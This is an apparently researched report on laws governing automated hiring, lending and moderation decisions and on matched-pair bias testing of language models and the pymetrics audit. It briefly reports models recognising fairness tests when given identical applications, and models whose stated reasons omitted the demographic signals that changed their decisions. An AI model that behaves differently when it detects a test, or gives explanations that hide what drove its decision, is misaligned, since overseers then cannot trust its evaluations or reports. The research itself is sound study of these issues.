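The Digital Services Act governs content moderation, which isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks that their systems, including moderation software, pose to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response, but sets no maximum rate of wrongful removals.

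An outside auditor checks these platforms every year. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to set out what it will change and to justify any recommendation it declines. It can keep the software running in the meantime, although the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. These platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The figures could reveal that the software makes more mistakes in Maltese than in German, but not that it makes more mistakes in one community's way of speaking German.

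### Who is liable for a vendor's model

Few of these laws require vendors to test their software, so a vendor's incentive to test depends largely on whether applicants can sue it. A federal court in California is considering that question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

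Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The judge dismissed a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That group could be very large, since Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software during the relevant period.

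The two rulings weaken the assumption that a vendor can leave compliance with discrimination law to its customers, though neither decides whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

A Colorado statute requires courts hearing suits under the state's existing discrimination laws to divide fault between vendor and deployer in proportion to each one's responsibility. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, marketed or agreed to. The act also voids contract clauses that shift the damages for one company's own discrimination onto the other. A vendor that sells a screening tool to a hospital therefore can't make the hospital pay for a flaw in the model.

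### What counts as human review

When a recruiter reads an applicant's file, her involvement can take the decision outside the rules on automation under some laws, but only fulfil a duty to supervise or review under others.

| Rule | What the person must have or do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have a real influence on the result | The decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the article doesn't apply |
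| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Be competent, trained and authorised, understand the system's limits, and be able to override it | The system meets the oversight duty but stays high-risk |
| California privacy regulations | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
| Colorado, first decision | Independently review substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The deployer can rebut the presumption that the act covers the tool |
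| Colorado, review on request | Meet the statutory definition of meaningful human review | The deployer has given the person the review |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

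The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to give one and the lender didn't have the information to do so.

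The referring court in Germany had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice didn't say how far reliance could fall below that and still be "strong". If a bank follows the score 99% of the time, the ruling probably applies. At 70%, lawyers could argue either way, and the bank's records of overrides would be important evidence. The ruling also suggests that a vendor that calculates hiring scores could be making the decision itself if employers follow those scores closely.

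In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, recognise the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to review every decision or sets a minimum time per case. If a hospital gave a well-trained recruiter an override button and 1,000 applications a day, any dispute would be over whether her oversight was "effective".

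California's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An early draft was broader, and critics complained that it could reach spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, according to the National Law Review. In the final version, the rules do not apply if a person understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to describe their tools as advisory. The regulations also leave out much of lending, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs.

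SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal. A predecessor, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. It would have required employers that relied primarily on such a system to have a person review its output and gather other evidence, such as managers' evaluations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's act has a much lower threshold than California's regulations. It covers a tool if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". Colorado's act would probably cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight, while California's regulations and New York City's audit law probably would not.

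The attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that make this threshold easier to apply. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an output influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process", unless the deployer proves otherwise. A fully automated rejection needs no presumption, because the output is the decision.

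To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information besides the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach a different result. Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

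Such evidence may be scarce. Staney writes that in 20 years in recruiting he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate. Employers have tracked speed instead, and a log showing ten seconds per file would count against them. Having the recruiter judge first and see the score afterwards would produce such evidence automatically.

The override rate needs to be read alongside the cases themselves. If the software is accurate, a careful reviewer will seldom disagree with it, but a careless or prejudiced one may disagree often. An employer could also tell recruiters to reverse a few harmless recommendations each month to create a record of human review.

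Business groups objected that the presumption was too broad. CCIA, a technology industry association, asked the state in *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) to exempt general-purpose AI tools where a person keeps full authority over the decision. The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an October draft under which the presumption depended partly on whether the output agreed with the outcome. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption just because both were right.

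The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, doesn't mention agreement. That answers part of the complaint, but careful employers still have paperwork to do. The burden seems reasonable, since only the employer knows how long a recruiter spent on a file and what she read. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption has to give notice and offer a review, but it hasn't been found to discriminate.

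Industry won an important point earlier, when the attorney general chose the second of two versions of the standard offered in the August draft. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that this version would make it easier to argue that a tool fell outside the act. Crenshaw welcomed the choice in the letter.

From the other side, Kara Williams, counsel for the privacy group EPIC, testified to the attorney general that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The act itself gives them one way to do so, because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model summarises the nurse's application and leaves out her licence, she could lose the interview even though the model never scored her.

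The act uses a separate definition for the review that a rejected person can request. Meaningful human review means review by someone the deployer has designated, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must:

- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output"; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, types of input and principal factors.

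The vendor doesn't have to reveal its source code or model weights. For the nurse, the primary evidence would be her application and the scanned licence, so a reviewer who looks only at the score of 54 and a summary wouldn't meet the definition. According to Staney, the adopted rules add that AI "may not assist" in this review. However, the statute sets no minimum time for the review, and a deployer can prove that a reviewer had training and authority much more easily than it can prove that the reviewer didn't default to the score. Experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that training and authority are enough.

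### What appeal an organisation must offer

For decades, Americans who are refused credit have had a right to an explanation but not to an appeal. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

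If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, give any credit score it used and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report. The applicant can dispute errors with the agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate. Neither statute requires the lender to reconsider. The self-employed borrower might learn that the lender thought his income was too low and send in his tax return, but the lender could still refuse the loan.

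Colorado's act adds that missing step. After an adverse decision, the deployer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask for more information, correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. Staney gives these deadlines from the act and the adopted rules:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the adverse decision | 30 days after the decision |
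| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

If the nurse asks for a review on the day she receives the explanation, the hospital might not finish it until 75 days after rejecting her. By then it may have filled the post. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* notes that the August draft dealt with pausing the outcome during a review. A pause would help a tenant facing the loss of a flat or a customer whose bank account is about to close. It is harder to arrange when 1,000 people have applied for one job.

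The right to correct data is also limited, because the act exempts opinions, predictions, scores and protected evaluations. The nurse can have the hospital record the licence that the software missed, but she can't demand that her score be corrected. She has to ask for the decision to be reconsidered, which the deployer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act doesn't define what is commercially reasonable. A bank that refuses a mortgage would struggle to argue that an hour of an employee's time for review costs too much. An employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year has a better argument, but errors in its software are also more harmful at that scale. If volume alone could excuse a deployer, the companies that automate most would owe the least review. According to Seyfarth, the attorney general's August draft addressed how to judge commercial reasonableness.

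People also need a good explanation of a decision to appeal it effectively. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required specific reasons and rejected a bare reference to internal policy, much as federal credit law does. It went further on inferences. If an employer rejected someone because software had inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and address, the notice would have had to identify both the inference and the data behind it. The deployer would also have had to disclose any score that was a principal reason for the decision.

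That information would give an applicant something concrete to contest. The October draft had a related provision that let people obtain their scores on request. Crenshaw objected that disclosure could expose proprietary models and help fraudsters reverse-engineer them. That risk is more plausible for fraud detection than for nursing applications, and the act already excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it covers. For lenders, the act avoids some duplication by accepting a federal credit notice that also meets Colorado's requirements.

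Companies also said they needed more time. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, wrote that lenders couldn't responsibly build the necessary review and documentation processes within weeks. It asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement, and the Chamber wanted at least twelve. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

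Nobody can enforce the act for now, because only the attorney general may do so and a court order has stopped him. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, describes the order that followed on April 27 as a stay the attorney general agreed to, while KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources* calls it a temporary restraining order. The legislature has since replaced the 2024 law, but Staney and Mills both describe enforcement as still suspended. Staney says the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

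Even without the order, enforcement would be light at first. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will generally require a business that uses covered technology for a significant decision to let people opt out. The business can instead offer an appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. An employer needs to offer neither if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception will want a bias test on file. New York City doesn't give rejected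 candidates an appeal. Employers there must tell candidates that they can request an alternative selection process, but don't have to provide one.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to appeal the fully automated decisions that it permits for a contract or with consent. They can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation generally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. There is no exception for reviews that are commercially unreasonable, but the right doesn't apply if a person had a real part in the original decision. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision, where a high-risk system contributed to a decision with serious effects.

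Colorado and the EU differ more sharply on online posts. Colorado's act expressly excludes content moderation, while the EU's Digital Services Act gives users an appeal in several stages. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send its author a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must give the facts, the law or platform rule involved, any use of automation, and the ways to contest the decision. The person whose post quoted a slur would learn that software had removed it as hate speech and could reply that the post was a complaint about abuse.

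Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the system can catch wrongful approvals as well as wrongful removals. The platform must act in a timely way, but the article sets no specific deadline. Small companies are generally exempt.

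If the complaint fails, or the user skips it, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and it usually can't recover its own costs if the user loses. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't force it to restore the post.

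## Tests with fictitious applicants, borrowers and posts

An organisation with no past applicants to test its software on can invent some. In a matched-pair test, the tester writes a complete application, copies it, and changes only the details that signal a person's group, such as the name. The software processes the two versions separately, and the tester compares the scores and decisions. The tester repeats this with many different applications.

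Suppose the hospital's software scores a nurse called Emily at 61 and an otherwise identical nurse called Lakisha at 58. With a cut-off of 60, only Emily gets an interview. If they had scored 75 and 72, both would have got one, but Lakisha's three-point penalty would remain. Comparing scores can therefore reveal a penalty that comparing decisions would miss, but the decisions show whether anyone lost an interview because of it.

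### From employers to language models

Economists first used the method on human recruiters. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues put that gap at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

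Experiments on employers are slow, and an employer who receives two identical résumés under different names may get suspicious. A tester can run thousands of such pairs through a language model before launch, and if the two versions are sent as separate requests, the first doesn't affect the response to the second. The tester can also ask for a score, a salary or a reason, and can repeat a request to see how much the answer varies by chance.

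### Language models that screen résumés

Gao and colleagues ran Kline's design on 14 language models. They used each model to decide whether to offer phone interviews to the applicants in 24,024 pairs, all for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, selected only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

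Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to train bias out of their models. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they included only one older model.

A small gap can also hide many cases in which an applicant gained or lost an interview because of a name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, changed its answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these changes cancelled out, which left a gap of 3.0 points.

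Tests of salary estimates have found the opposite bias. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for six ethnic groups and gave them to five mostly older models. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one set of tests. The models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man. A test that covered only interviews or only pay would therefore miss one of the two biases.

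Part of the salary gap came from the wording of the résumés rather than the applicant's sex. Keita and colleagues had given the male and female versions different descriptions, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". They then swapped the names and descriptions separately on 300 résumés. When the description stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions produced the rest, and an employer could reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

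The results also depend on how closely the test resembles real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed almost no bias when instructed not to discriminate, then added a company's name, location and description of its culture to the instructions. One model's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Telling models to accept only the top 10% of candidates could also produce a gap. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, so a recruiter could not have detected the bias by reading the explanations.

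The wording of the job advert matters too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "dominant". Their prompts stated the candidate's sex, which few real applications do. Still, an employer can easily use its own adverts in the test.

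The results may also conflict because some testers have models score applicants one at a time, while others have them rank several together. In *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Native American résumés almost the same average score, 4.42 and 4.43. When it ranked five résumés at a time, the Black candidate's average place was 1.7 and the Native American candidate's was 4.3. But the ranked résumés came from different original candidates, so differences in qualifications may explain some of the gap.

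Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the effect of format more carefully on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They combined 12 applications with 40 names in each of three fields: hiring, lending and emergency care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models selected about 56% of applicants for interview overall, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

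Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test showed that the order of the list can matter as much as the names. The applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. In standardised units, that was about twice the largest effect of any group's names, although the difference could be chance. Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. One reworded prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01.

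The newest of these models therefore look close to neutral when the only signal is a name and the prompt is short. An employer can't assume this will hold with its own prompt, because the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked neutral until the prompt became realistic.

### Whether the software picks the better applicant

Software that chose at random would pass all the tests described so far if it ran on enough pairs. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether models can recognise the better candidate. They had language models write résumés that met the requirements of real job descriptions. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added preferred ones, to make pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. Other pairs had equal qualifications but different signals of race and sex. The model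 being tested could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

The table gives results for some of the nine models. Ranges show the difference between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
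| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on close pairs, but its errors were safer than those of Llama 3.1 8B. In 94% of them it declined to choose, so a recruiter could have taken over. Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in 65% of its errors, and it usually picked one even when the two were equal.

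When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified applicants, White men had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. A model can therefore be good at identifying qualifications and still favour applicants by race or sex when their qualifications are equal. The models were also less accurate on real applicants. On anonymised résumés from an online forum, they chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. Few real applicants have everything a rival has plus one more qualification, so a high score on this test is a minimum requirement and does not show that the software can predict good work.

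### Loan applications

Lenders can use real financial details without using real people's identities. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs of applications from US mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Both applications in a pair had the same income, loan size and debts. One gave the minority share and relative income of the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other gave those figures for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area.

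Three of the four small open models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of it adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama refused 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the White-neighbourhood versions. Its approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, an impact ratio of 0.69.

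Mistral would have passed a test of decisions alone, but the reasons it gave differed by neighbourhood. Among the New York applications that it refused in both versions, it listed "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White ones. US credit law requires specific reasons, and "other" doesn't identify anything a borrower could dispute, such as a wrong income figure. The finance model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

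Telling a model to be fair didn't reliably narrow the gap. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. An instruction to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's to 6.8. A lender that adds such an instruction needs to run the test again.

The gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The models had no information on credit scores or savings, so the neighbourhood may have carried more weight than usual. The prompt also stated the minority share, which a lender can leave out. Agarwal and colleagues add that they didn't use each model's own chat format and that lenders are more likely to use larger models.

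The lending test by Vohra and Ravikiran used larger models and varied only the names. It found no significant difference in approvals, and ratings for Black names were 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale. Because the two studies differ in their models, signals and prompts, they don't show that newer models no longer have the problem. A lender could test its own system for bias by varying every input that might reveal a borrower's background, including the address.

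### Dialect, identity terms and language in online posts

For moderation software, the tester writes a harmless post and changes its dialect, language or the group it mentions. "He been working all day and they still ain't paid him" should get the same result as "He has been working all day and they still haven't paid him". "My neighbours are Muslim" should get the same result as "My neighbours are Methodist". The tester also needs abusive posts to check that the software removes an insult whichever group it targets. Tests across languages need native speakers, because a literal translation can turn a mild joke into an insult.

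Early software did badly on tests like these. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, described a model that scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" was far more common in the toxic comments it learned from than in the rest. Adding harmless sentences with such words to the training data reduced the problem. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. They compared different tweets rather than two versions of the same one, so the subject matter may explain part of the gap. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the data, since labellers called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

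More recent moderation services still make some of these mistakes. In a study published in 2025, David Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate, while missing hate speech in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Such services could also wrongly flag a user who quotes a slur to complain about it.

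General-purpose language models also react to dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine open models picked up signs of identity from the prose of résumés even when names were removed. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their reassuring results on names may not carry over to dialect. A platform that replaces a classifier with a language model should therefore test for dialect bias again, even if the new model does well on names.

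### What a matched pair can miss

The method's main strength is isolating a cause. If two applications differ only in the name, and the gap between their results is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the name caused it. But besides race or sex, names can suggest income, education and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, so a gap between applicants named Emily and Lakisha may partly reflect assumptions about class.

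A name can also be too weak a signal to reveal bias. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, changed the names in Indian interview transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region and found no significant effect on two models' scores. Yet the same models gave 100 anonymised Indian transcripts lower scores than 100 from the UK. The gap may reflect experience rather than bias, because the Indian speakers were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and may have had more to describe. But if the models do score Indian ways of speaking lower, a test that changes only the name won't detect it.

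Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They had ranked all the copies equal every time, but they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so such a test can't reveal a preference. When the four applications also differed in quality, the models described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. Testers should therefore send applications one at a time or mix them with others of varying quality.

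Even a perfect matched-pair test gives no information about the people who will apply, so the hospital still needs to compare selection rates among real applicants.

### Setting a pass mark for matched pairs

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, proposes a way to grade these tests as pass, investigate or fail. Testers set the thresholds before running the test and include applicants who don't meet the job's requirements. Without unqualified applicants, software could pass by giving a bonus to everyone from one group, qualified or not.

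Their ranking measures have a serious gap, however. They compare each version of an applicant only with other applicants of the same version. If the software took the same amount off every woman's score, the women's order wouldn't change, and the ranking measures would show no bias. Only the separate check on scores could detect the penalty, and that check allows an average shift of up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a real pool of men and women, a shift that size could determine who makes the shortlist. The auditor should instead apply the employer's actual cut-off, or place both versions among the same competitors.

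With a fixed cut-off, the calculation needs only the pairs in which the decision changed. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the man's version passes, and c the number in which only the woman's version passes:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

upper bound = gap + 1.645 × √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

Suppose the hospital tests 2,000 different applications. The software selects only the man's version in 40 pairs and only the woman's in 30, so the gap is 0.5 percentage points, with an upper bound of 1.2 points. If the software selects about 20% of applicants, a limit of 2 points corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.9. The upper bound is below that limit, so the software passes. A stricter limit than 0.8 makes sense here because the paired applicants have identical qualifications, which leaves nothing to justify a gap. The auditor should repeat the calculation with the sexes reversed,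 since newer models often favour women.

Pairing also makes the test more precise. If the hospital compared 2,000 men with 2,000 different women at the same selection rate, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. However, the 2,000 applications must differ in more than the applicant's name. Putting 50 names on each of 40 applications also produces 2,000 versions, but it shows only how the software treats those 40.

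The hospital should set a limit on changed decisions as well as on the gap. In this example, 70 nurses, or 3.5%, got a different result because of the name or by chance. To separate the two, the auditor can run the same applications again unchanged. If nearly as many decisions change, chance explains most of the differences, and the hospital can send applicants close to the cut-off to a recruiter.

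The auditor should also check that the test can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in their ranking data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. The hospital's auditor could lower the women's scores until the gap reaches 3 points and confirm that the software fails the test. The auditor can also remove the nursing licence from some applications and require the software to prefer the licensed nurse in at least 95% of pairs, a rate that random choice would almost never reach. These tests should use the exact prompt, job advert and model version that the hospital plans to use. A new prompt or advert should cancel the pass, as a new model does.

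## Audits of live hiring tools and online platforms

Pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, is a rare case in which outsiders have examined both a vendor's tests before launch and the results afterwards. In 2020 one team of researchers checked how pymetrics tested its models for bias and found that the tests worked as the company had described. Yet when another team later analysed the models' recommendations to 156 employers, it found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions with enough data.

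### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants played at least 12 short games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each new client, pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like the client's best employees. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the three sets of players pymetrics used.

| Set | Players | Purpose |
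|---|---|---|
| In group | Usually 50 to 100 of the client's high-performing employees | Show the model whom to look for |
| Out group | A sample from pymetrics' database, chosen to resemble likely applicants | Give the model a comparison |
| Bias group | Usually over 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, in equal proportions | Test the finished model |

Pymetrics trained the model on the first two sets, which contained no information on sex or race. It then ran the model on the bias group and compared selection rates. The lowest group's rate had to be more than 0.8 of the highest group's at both the median score and the 70th percentile. If the model failed, a data scientist looked for another combination of game results that predicted well with a smaller gap in selection rates. If no combination passed, pymetrics could ask the client to reconsider which employees counted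 as high performers. Pymetrics said it never deployed a model that had failed.

This was a real acceptance criterion, with a number fixed in advance and a consequence for failure. But it was looser than the hospital's, because it applied to the measured ratio rather than the lower confidence bound. The data scientist could also keep revising the model against the same bias group until it passed.

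### What the outside audit checked

Pymetrics gave auditors from Northeastern University its source code and the completed work files for seven models. It had picked five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. For the seventh, it also provided the full data.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five ethnic groups |
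| Do the models use sex or race as inputs? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model through by supplying manipulated employee data? | Every attempt failed |
| Can an employee release an untested model? | The software allows it, but a second data scientist reviews each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares its data distort the test? | Its method of filling in missing game results affected groups differently, but not enough to matter |

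*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the full report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the audit's limits. Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university. To protect their independence, the auditors collected the money before delivering any findings, published the contract and kept the right to report bad results. They also didn't tell pymetrics which tests they would run.

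The audit's limits matter more than the payment. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of sex and ethnicity. They also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics rechecked its models once they were in use. They therefore established that pymetrics ran the test it advertised, but not that models passing it would treat real applicants equally. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early public audits of hiring systems, argues that audits will not produce accountability on their own.

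### What the models did with real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The table compares the pooled results with those for individual positions. Adverse impact again requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap, and the last column shows the results after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

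| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 10.6% |

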